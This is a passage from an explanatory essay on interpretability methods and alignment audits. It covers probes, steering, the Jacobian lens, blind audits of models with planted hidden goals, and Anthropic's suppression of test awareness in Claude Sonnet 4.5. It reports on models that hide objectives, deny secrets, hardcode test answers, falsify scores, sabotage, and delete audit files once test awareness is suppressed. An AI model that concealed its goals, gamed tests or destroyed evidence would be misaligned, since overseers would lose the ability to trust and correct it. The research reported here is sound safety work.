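This matters for steering, because a steering vector adds the same step to every activation. The point (0.25, 1.56) has an angle of 81 degrees, which is closer to Wednesday's 103 than to Tuesday's 51, so a model that depends only on the angle might still answer "Wednesday". But the same vector moves Friday from (−0.90, −0.43) to (−1.28, 0.35), whose angle is closest to Thursday's, so the answer moves back a day instead of forward. Making the vector stronger doesn't help either, because however many times one adds it to Monday, the angle never gets past 116 degrees, which is still closest to Wednesday's. Such curvature could be one reason steering vectors often lose their effect outside the examples they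 came from.

Probes work much better. A probe that measures activations along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday every time. Someone could train one such probe for each day and get perfect scores without discovering that the days form a circle.

Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat plane that linear methods can find. The circles are non-linear only in the sense that a single line doesn't capture them, since the plane has two dimensions. Some of the argument over whether features are linear is therefore about which sense of "linear" to use.

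### Counting characters along a curve

Researchers at Anthropic later found a more elaborate curve in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model continues text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, with no visual layout, so to predict where a line ends it has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

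A linear probe on activations from an early layer explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the character count. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95 per cent of the curve's variation took six dimensions. A linear probe can score this well on either shape, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it twists in others.

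The extra dimensions let the model compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare two activations by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If both quantities lay along a straight line, this would multiply the two numbers. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would then give nearly the same result as a count of 23 in a 100-character line (2,250 and 2,300), although the first line is nearly full and the second has 77 characters left. With points on a curve, the result depends on the angle between them and is largest when they align.

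Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, so that the two line up when the count is slightly below the width. One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the model combines several heads with different offsets. A curve also keeps 150 counts far enough apart without making the activations for high counts enormously larger than those for low ones, as a single line would.

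Some of this computation involves little curvature. In the model's late layers, the space left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers checked the account by intervening on the model. Removing the six-dimensional subspace damaged predictions of line endings much more than other predictions, and swapping in the activations for a different count changed whether the model ended the line. They also constructed "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting. These illusions are a modest example of leverage, because knowing the mechanism helps a tester choose which inputs to try, though a purely behavioural search might have found them too.

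### Whether the units belong to the model or to the tool

In the line-ending study, the researchers first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They got further with a 10-million-unit crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of its units responded to position in the line, each over a range that overlapped with its neighbours. One responded to counts of roughly 35 to 55, for example, and another to 45 to 65. Together the ten units approximated the whole curve. Similar units appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, although some split into more specialised ones.

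This agreement between dictionaries is not typical of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units per SAE, only 30 per cent of the features matched. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence against a complete list of basic units. Larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones lacked, but their units could often be broken down further. A unit for Einstein, for example, could be broken down into units for scientists, Germany and famous people.

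Two SAEs could find different features and still recover the same structure in the model. One might cover the circle of days with seven narrow units and another with four broad ones, with no units in common. The circle would then be part of the model, and only its division into units would come from the SAE.

To tell a real feature from an artefact, researchers need different tools to agree and an intervention to work. The circle for the days of the week meets both conditions. Engels and colleagues found it by grouping SAE units and also by examining the directions in which the activations vary most. In Mistral, interventions in layer 8 shifted the model's scores for the answers by 2.58 when they used a circle fitted directly to the activations, and by 2.01 when they used the plane from the SAE. The SAE's plane was more robust when the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting.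 It still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect.

Such checks take a lot of work, but a unit's label is a poor substitute for them. A follow-up on openly available models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also reports units that respond to particular ranges of position, but the units' automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they let functions of any complexity, not just linear ones, translate activations into concepts. In one experiment, such functions perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. One reason to restrict the translation to linear maps is therefore to avoid finding whatever one hopes to find. The circle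 experiments keep this safeguard because they used a linear map from activations to the circle.

### The Jacobian lens

Some of the best recent evidence that concepts can have their own directions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

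They began with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the model's final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they averaged this table over a thousand prompts and over many positions in the text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is an activation in layer ℓ, and h_final is an activation in the final layer at the same position or a later one. Averaging removes links between the two that hold only in one context. In a recipe, an activation for "yellow" might make the model more likely to write "lemon", but when its effect is averaged over a thousand varied prompts, it should mainly favour "yellow" itself.

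To read an activation h, the researchers apply this average table and then the model's own last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model produce. Each token gets its own direction in each layer, and nobody has to train a dictionary or collect labelled examples.

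One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. For example, an activation with 5 units along the spider direction and 1 along the ant direction would then have 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

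The spider direction might have contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of animals and other intermediate concepts took effect earlier than the answer swaps, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so they were probably changing a step that came before the answer.

Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same swap, replacing France with China, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider test with 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or that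 the lens directions for number words don't match how the model represents them. A mismatch would not be surprising, given the curves that Gurnee and colleagues found for counts.

The model also seems to use the lens directions, which is evidence that they are more than a product of the method. The researchers made separate vectors for the intermediate concepts by averaging activations, then split each vector into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions, swapping it changed the answer in only 6 per cent of trials. The model's weights fit this pattern, since in the middle layers the next processing step amplified lens directions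 up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

One experiment returned to counting characters. When the model only had to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, no number words appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, number words appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The count was available to the model in all three cases, but it only took a form that the lens could detect when the model had to report it or reason with it.

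This limits what researchers can conclude from an empty reading. They do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the lens directions, and they note that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them, as line breaking does. The lens also shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related, and some lists make no sense to anyone.

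### Whether deception is one thing inside a model

People know what to look for when the concept is spiders or countries. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that researchers don't yet know this for deception, and that better tools for finding features might not tell them. Calling a model deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and intentions, whereas interpretability researchers describe how it computes, in terms of directions, circuits and so on. Anyone who builds a deception detector from a model's mechanisms needs some way to infer beliefs and intentions from those mechanisms.

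In the convenient case, one variable in the computation corresponds to one intention. Refusal may work this way, since researchers have found a direction that reliably makes models refuse requests. The essay describes several ways deception could be different. It might consist of simpler states, each with its own variable. A model might represent the same thing in several overlapping ways and use one or another depending on how someone phrases a question. Or deception might have no variable at all. A chess program that searches through possible moves can favour a good one even though no single part of its algorithm represents the knowledge that the move is good. The whole search constitutes that knowledge. The essay compares looking for such a variable to the mistake made by a visitor in an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who sees Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then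 asks where the university is.

The essay is about strategic deception, in which a model would act differently if the situation were different. A model trained to always say that the sky is green isn't strategically deceptive, and neither is one that flatters every user out of habit. A detector for false statements would therefore flag some harmless models, and it could miss one that misleads people with true statements.

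The essay proposes studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires. These include representing what other people believe, representing the model's own situation, inferring things about a particular user, pursuing long-term goals and reasoning without writing it down. Researchers can already observe many of these without waiting for a model to scheme. But most of them are also useful for honest work. A good tutor, for instance, has to work out what a student wrongly believes. A detector for the separate abilities would raise constant false alarms unless researchers also learned which combinations matter.

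This argument shows only that deception might lack a direction. A probe can sometimes detect a behaviour even when nobody knows how the model produces it, as with the hidden coding behaviour described earlier. But a probe that detects one planted behaviour may not generalise to a different kind of deception.

The Jacobian lens gives some evidence on both sides. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined a model organism that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, first from documents about cheating and then through practice on such tasks. The researchers asked it for an ordinary program that checks credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. At the start of its answer, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a comparison model without this training, the lens listed words such as "code" and "request". Across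 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens listed almost none of the deception-related words for the comparison model.

The researchers interpret these words as a sign of deceptive intent. However, many of them had already appeared after the model had trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating. Training on a lot of text about cheating might make such words more active without creating any intention to cheat. It is also unclear how much the lens adds to behavioural testing. The model's answers to these ordinary prompts showed no sign of misbehaviour, but it still misbehaved on longer agentic coding tasks, so a behavioural tester who tried those could have caught it. The lens would help most when nobody knows which tasks to try.

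Other cases suggest that models represent deception as a family of related concepts rather than a single variable. During audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "panic" and "fake" when the model invented a software bug, "manipulation" when it falsified a system's performance scores instead of improving the system, and "hiding" and "secret" when it silently corrected a tool's output. With Opus 4.5, "fake" and "fraud" appeared while the model was reading false search results that a tester had planted. So the same word can appear when the model fabricates something and when it recognizes someone else's fabrication, and an alarm that responded to "fake" would confuse the two. But the lens can only show single tokens, so even a single concept might appear as several words.

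### What each use of internals requires

Probes depend the least on features being real and linear. A probe's training examples must be separable in the activations, but the direction it finds need not be a natural unit of the model. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent in Google DeepMind's tests would be just as accurate if every SAE unit were arbitrary. A probe can often detect curved features too, just as it can detect Tuesday on the circle of days. A probe for deception is more likely to fail if deception is several things, because it may detect only the kinds in its training data, and its accuracy on those would not show that it misses others.

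Steering depends more on linearity. If a feature lies on a circle, adding one vector to every activation will sometimes have the wrong effect, as it did with Friday. Researchers can still intervene, but they have to know the feature's shape and set the position on it directly. That takes more work for each concept and reduces steering's advantage over changing the prompt. However, such an intervention can also show how the model reaches its answer, which a prompt can't.

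An explanation of one behaviour can be sound even if much about features in general remains in doubt. If changing the character count moves the line break as predicted, it hardly matters whether another SAE would have divided the curve into ten units or fifteen. The finding also doesn't depend on whether the model represents deception as a direction. Similarly, if swapping two concepts changes a model's decision, an investigator has learned something about that decision even if the lens misses most of what the model computes.

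Showing that a concept is absent requires far more than showing that one is present. As with the search for a deception circuit described earlier, finding nothing in a dictionary of features proves little unless the dictionary covers everything relevant that the model represents. Another training run should also produce the same list. Any dangerous concept would have to take a form the dictionary can capture, and deception would have to appear as a recognisable entry or a known combination of entries.

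## Blind audits of models with a planted goal

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew which concept or behaviour they were looking for, but someone auditing a new model usually doesn't. A blind audit recreates this situation with a model organism. One group plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can compare how much different kinds of access help the investigators.

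### The hidden objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. If the reward model is biased, for example towards flattery, the chatbot can learn to exploit the bias. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit such biases in general and to hide that it was doing so.

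Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks's team trained the original model. The team began with synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, an answer scores higher if it recommends a film, puts chocolate in a recipe or writes numbers with needless decimal places. The team then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit the biases and conceal that objective. Concealment also served the objective, because one supposed bias was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

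The researchers left five biases out of the later training, so the model's training included only written descriptions of them. In the replication with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the model exploited those five as well. This suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. An auditor who noticed only the odd film recommendation would therefore have found an effect of the objective without identifying the objective itself.

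Four teams investigated the original model, and three of them found its objective. The team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

### Two readings of the result

People who favour studying internals stress that failure. The model had learned to deflect questions about its objective, so talking to it was a poor way to discover it. Every team with deeper access succeeded.

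The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, which complicates this reading. To separate the effects of the two, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind points out that a small share of the data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search", a search for text by its meaning. The team doubts that this would work on a real misaligned model, but it still calls the experiment great work and counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

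Developers can search their own training data, but a flaw that arises by itself is unlikely to come with thousands of documents describing it, as the planted goal did. Those documents also helped the internal tools, because the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the original interpretability audit was trained on them.

At least one behavioural method worked better than ordinary conversation. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message, or complete a text about an assistant with strange habits, on the theory that it had learned secrecy only for its own answers. The user messages it wrote revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and the completed texts did so in 11.4 per cent.

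In the replication, these tricks revealed almost nothing after the model was trained to conceal its objective. The team then tried a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents about reward models. They found a unit that was active both on those documents and when the model exploited biases, for example by recommending films or adding decimals. However, they found it by ranking units on prompts from the model's own training data, and in the original Llama it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

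### Models that keep a secret

In later experiments, the auditor had one tool at a time. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use knowledge they denied having. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed encoded instructions hidden in the prompt. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret.

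The most effective methods were behavioural. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. Another was having the model write the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, although guessing would get the gender right half the time. All the methods did badly when the auditor asked directly about the secret word, because training had suppressed that exact word, but asking for it in another language helped.

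The internal methods included SAEs and the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to see which words they make most likely. These methods helped the auditor more consistently than simple baselines but less than prefilling. The same readings gave little or no help when taken from the model before it was trained on the secret, so the signal came from the secret.

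Cywiński and colleagues had assumed that a model must represent its secret to use it. Their explanation for the weaker results is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations during a refusal often contain no trace of it. An auditor who reads activations therefore still has to choose good prompts, which is also the main skill in behavioural testing.

### AuditBench

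Three kinds of secret are too few to rank tools in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hardcoding test answers to fake solutions to impossible programming problems.

The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, in one of two ways. The milder training showed the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. Together, these combinations produced 56 models.

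The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 set-ups.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Tools for prefilling, completing plain text and writing the user's messages made no real difference when the agent had to operate them itself. When a helper model wrote a batch of varied inputs for them, they were the three best tools, with success rates of 51.6 per cent for prefilling, 53.2 per cent for user messages and 58.0 per cent for text completion.

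The internal tools were two kinds of steering vector, an SAE, the logit lens, and an activation verbaliser, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Their average effect depended on how the target had been trained:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
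| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Even in the row most favourable to internals, the behavioural tools with a helper did better. On this benchmark, access to internals gave little or no advantage over the best behavioural method. But the SAE, the logit lens and the verbaliser only returned readings from 50 fixed prompts, while the helper behind the behavioural tools could write up to 100 new inputs at a time and follow the agent's hints. Part of the difference may therefore come from better-designed tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that more work on the tools could improve the results.

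How much the internal tools helped varied a lot between planted behaviours. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with the SAE, whose active units concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with the verbaliser and 15 with prefilling by a helper. None of the internal tools helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when a helper had the models write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

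### Evidence that the auditor does not use

While building the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without the agent by checking whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests did not reliably help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and explain it with examples rather than a single correlation.

The agent sometimes ignored a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to misconduct it hadn't engaged in, and the agent then investigated these false confessions. With this tool the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with chat alone.

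The agent also sometimes misinterpreted relevant evidence. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the SAE showed units for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a good clue for someone who already suspects hardcoding, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. It misread behavioural evidence too. When transcripts plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, the agent mistook this for flattery.

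These failures are partly due to Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by 2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. If it does, tools whose output is accurate but hard to interpret would benefit most, and that might favour methods that use a model's internals.

Some evidence suggests that behavioural testing has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. However, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic has since used such agents to audit models it released.

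### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses at it. A developer deciding whether to release a model has a harder question, because there may be nothing to find. The developer has to judge how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure them.

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model is flawed after a clean result is

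p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the probability p that a model has a flaw is 20 per cent before the audit, and the audit detects 58 per cent of flaws, the rate of the best AuditBench tool, a clean result lowers that probability to 9.5 per cent. If the audit detects 22 per cent, the average success rate on the hardest models, a clean result lowers it to about 16 per cent. The audit would have to detect about 96 per cent of flaws for a clean result to bring the probability below 1 per cent.

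An audit can measure false alarms only if it includes harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained in concealment, so the result supports only the claim that such an audit would catch open sabotage.

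In May 2025 Nanda questioned the hope that studying a model's internals could detect deception better than behavioural tests. The usual argument, which he had once believed, is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but its thoughts would be much harder to fake. Nanda objected that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Interpretability has its own flaws, including overlapping features, errors in the tools and the difficulty of showing that deception is absent. He also asked whether researchers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model.

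He concluded that, without a breakthrough, neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning safeguards with something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was less sure what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve.

To get around the problem of absence, one reply proposed that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever was hiding in the rest. A second commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny part of a model it addressed. A further reply objected that researchers currently define understanding too loosely for this plan. For example, an SAE's reconstruction can carry information in the exact values of its units that isn't covered by their labels. A stricter definition might solve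 that problem, but many rules that each make sense could still combine in ways nobody expects. The main doubt in this reply was whether anyone could reach that level of understanding.

One commenter in the discussion defended internals by arguing, as Barez and colleagues also do, that a safe model and a dangerous one can give the same answers on every test. The commenter added that two models that behave identically on all possible inputs would be equally safe, so the argument concerns inputs that the tests didn't cover. An internal tool would still have to recognise the difference between the two models.

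A researcher in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from misaligned models, agreed with Nanda's scepticism and doubted that evidence from internals alone would convince people that a model is deceptive. Finding a deceptive model isn't enough if nobody else believes the finding. A record of what the model did may be easier to act on than a list of active units.

Nanda still wanted safeguards to include readings of a model's internals, because these may be wrong in different cases from behavioural tests and can help testers design better ones. He also thought that early transformative systems would be easier to evaluate than superintelligence but still dangerous, so imperfect methods could do a lot of good. Even for those systems, he would probably not have chosen internals first. He mentioned reading the chain of thought, editing it so that a model believes it has concluded it is not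 in a test, and questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The weight these audits deserve depends on whether success on planted flaws predicts success on flaws that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures how much tools help an agent predict a model's behaviour, calls this unclear. A planted flaw can make either kind of method look better than it is.

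Narrow training can leave an unusually visible trace in a model's internals, so these audits may overstate how well internal tools work. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the model that had a secret word almost entirely on conversations about that word. This biased its activations towards the secret and made the internal tools "unrealistically effective". The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. They warn that a secret that emerges from long, varied training may be spread more widely through the model and be harder to read.

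The way the behaviour was planted also helped behavioural tools. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on AuditBench models that had learned it from documents and had received the milder training against confessing it. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more of them. On models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had received the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

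The training that plants a flaw can also hide it from auditing tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied models released by other groups and found that training had damaged many of them. For example, some models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car had been trained only to answer yes or no. When an auditor asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no reasons.

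The researchers retrained 80 such models on pairs of better and worse answers, which preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most ability. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the lens worked better on models that scored higher on general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). All of these models are small, and a correlation doesn't show that the damage itself obscured the flaw. But these results mean that one can't simply assume planted flaws are easier for internal tools to find.

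A commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out another difference between commercial models and model organisms. Companies put far more effort into training a friendly and reassuring manner than researchers put into training the outputs of a test model. Prefilling may work on a model organism because the model has only weakly learned to keep its secret. If training has shaped the outputs of commercial models much more thoroughly than their activations, studying internals could help more with those models than any of these audits suggest. Someone who believes this can accept all of AuditBench's results and still prefer to work on internals.

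Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by producing flaws in the way they would plausibly arise in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes this for models that become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. If a test model acquires its flaw in roughly the same way as a model outside the experiment would, the two are more likely to represent it similarly. But the experimenters still choose tasks that allow cheating, so they know roughly what kind of flaw to look for.

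## Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the audits described above, the organisers had planted the flaws, so they could check every answer. A developer about to release a commercial model has no list of known flaws to check against. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model did nothing wrong on several alignment tests, but it kept saying that it was being tested. It might have been better behaved than earlier models, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

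Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on abilities and risks published with the model, describes an attempt to find out by changing the model's activations. Anthropic believes this was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

### Tests that the model recognised

The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and can delete audit files that link its recommendations to payments it receives. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test in more than 80 of the scenarios.

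One behavioural remedy is to discard the runs in which the model mentions a test and score the rest. Here that would leave fewer than 20 runs, which is too few because a model that misbehaves 8 per cent of the time would have about a one in five chance of getting through 20 runs without a bad action. The remedy also fails if a model can recognise a test without saying so.

The researchers looked for unspoken recognition by comparing the final model with a copy saved earlier in post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and looked for units that had become more active on the tests. On the honeypots, the largest increase was in a unit for fake or suspicious content. Units for machine-generated text and for discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on some tests. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations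 on the prompts alone, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

A second method needed no activations. For each possible next token, the researchers took the scores that the new model and an older one gave it, and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

With α at 1, the amplified model mentioned tests earlier and more often, even in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 itself had said nothing about a test. So some of the evidence for unspoken awareness came from the model's outputs, although outsiders would need token probabilities from both models to repeat the analysis.

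### Subtracting a direction

Neither method shows whether the awareness affects what the model does. For that, the researchers used steering vectors. They made some of them like the vector for the medical assistant described earlier, but from a single pair of prompts. One prompt announced a fictional scenario and the other, in otherwise identical words, a real one:

v = h(fictional) − h(real)

Subtraction cancels much of what the two sentences have in common. The researchers then removed a multiple of the vector at every token while the model worked through a honeypot,

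h′ = h − c·v

which should push the model towards treating the scenario as real. They made four vectors like this. Another contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. They took ten more directions from SAE units, including the ones that had grown during training and one for living in a simulation or a dream. They set the strength c by trial and error, because a weak push does nothing and a strong one produces gibberish, and they excluded garbled transcripts.

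Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less. The effect on its conduct varied much more:

| Test in the study by Anthropic | Runs mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
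| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model's employer has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to reveal the model's part in it. Maintenance will soon make it possible to delete files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to touch the evidence. When researchers subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to it.

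To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE units at the same strength as the chosen ones. Mentions of tests fell by less than with the chosen units, and the model took no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the SAE directions but a looser one for the vectors made from prompt pairs, because those vectors varied in length and the researchers scaled them separately.

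Nanda writes that the steering revealed misalignment at a rate of "roughly 8%". That agrees with the highest result in the system card, but most directions produced much less misalignment. Because the figure is the worst result from 14 directions at hand-tuned strengths, it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in use.

Nanda adds that the model was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Anthropic's researchers are more cautious. They found no sign that the model was trying to fool them, although they describe these experiments as far from conclusive. They suspect that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even with its test awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4, so they attribute only part of its improvement to that awareness.

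Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise concludes that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model. There is behavioural evidence for this too. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the model also improved in some test situations that could occur identically in ordinary use, where it has no way to tell the difference.

### What else the vector might carry

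The vector may contain more than test awareness. Suppose that in a made-up layer, the direction (1, 0) represents "this is a test" and (0, 1) represents "act ethically", and that a contrast between prompts gives the vector (0.8, 0.6). If the model's activation on a honeypot is (3, 2), subtracting 3 times the vector leaves (0.6, 0.2). This reduces test awareness from 3 to 0.6, as intended, but it also reduces the push to act ethically from 2 to 0.2. If the model then deletes the files, researchers can't tell which change was responsible.

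Anthropic raises this possibility but considers it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the texts that activate the chosen units don't appear to be about ethics. This is reasonable but not decisive, since a unit's label proved little in the tests with random SAEs described earlier. The random units don't settle the question either, because they probably have little to do with tests or ethics and so would have no effect under either explanation.

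The researchers also looked for the same relationship without steering. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier copy of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four test-related units predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The units are therefore somewhat related to natural misbehaviour, but they would also be if they carried ethical content.

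A sharper check would be to suppress the same directions in situations the model already treats as real. There would be little test awareness to remove, so if misbehaviour rose just as much, the vector would have to be causing it in some other way. In the financial-crimes test, which comes closest to this, the model rarely mentioned a test and suppression produced no misbehaviour. But Sonnet 4.5 may have been so far from committing those crimes that even a vector with some unethical effect would not have made it commit them.

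Model organisms offer another way to check what such a vector does. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If the trained difference is harmless, such as a change in how the model formats its answers, a vector that removes it probably acts on the model's recognition of tests, since there is no misconduct for the vector to promote. This would validate the method for making the vector, though a vector made the same way for Sonnet 4.5 could still have effects beyond suppressing test awareness.

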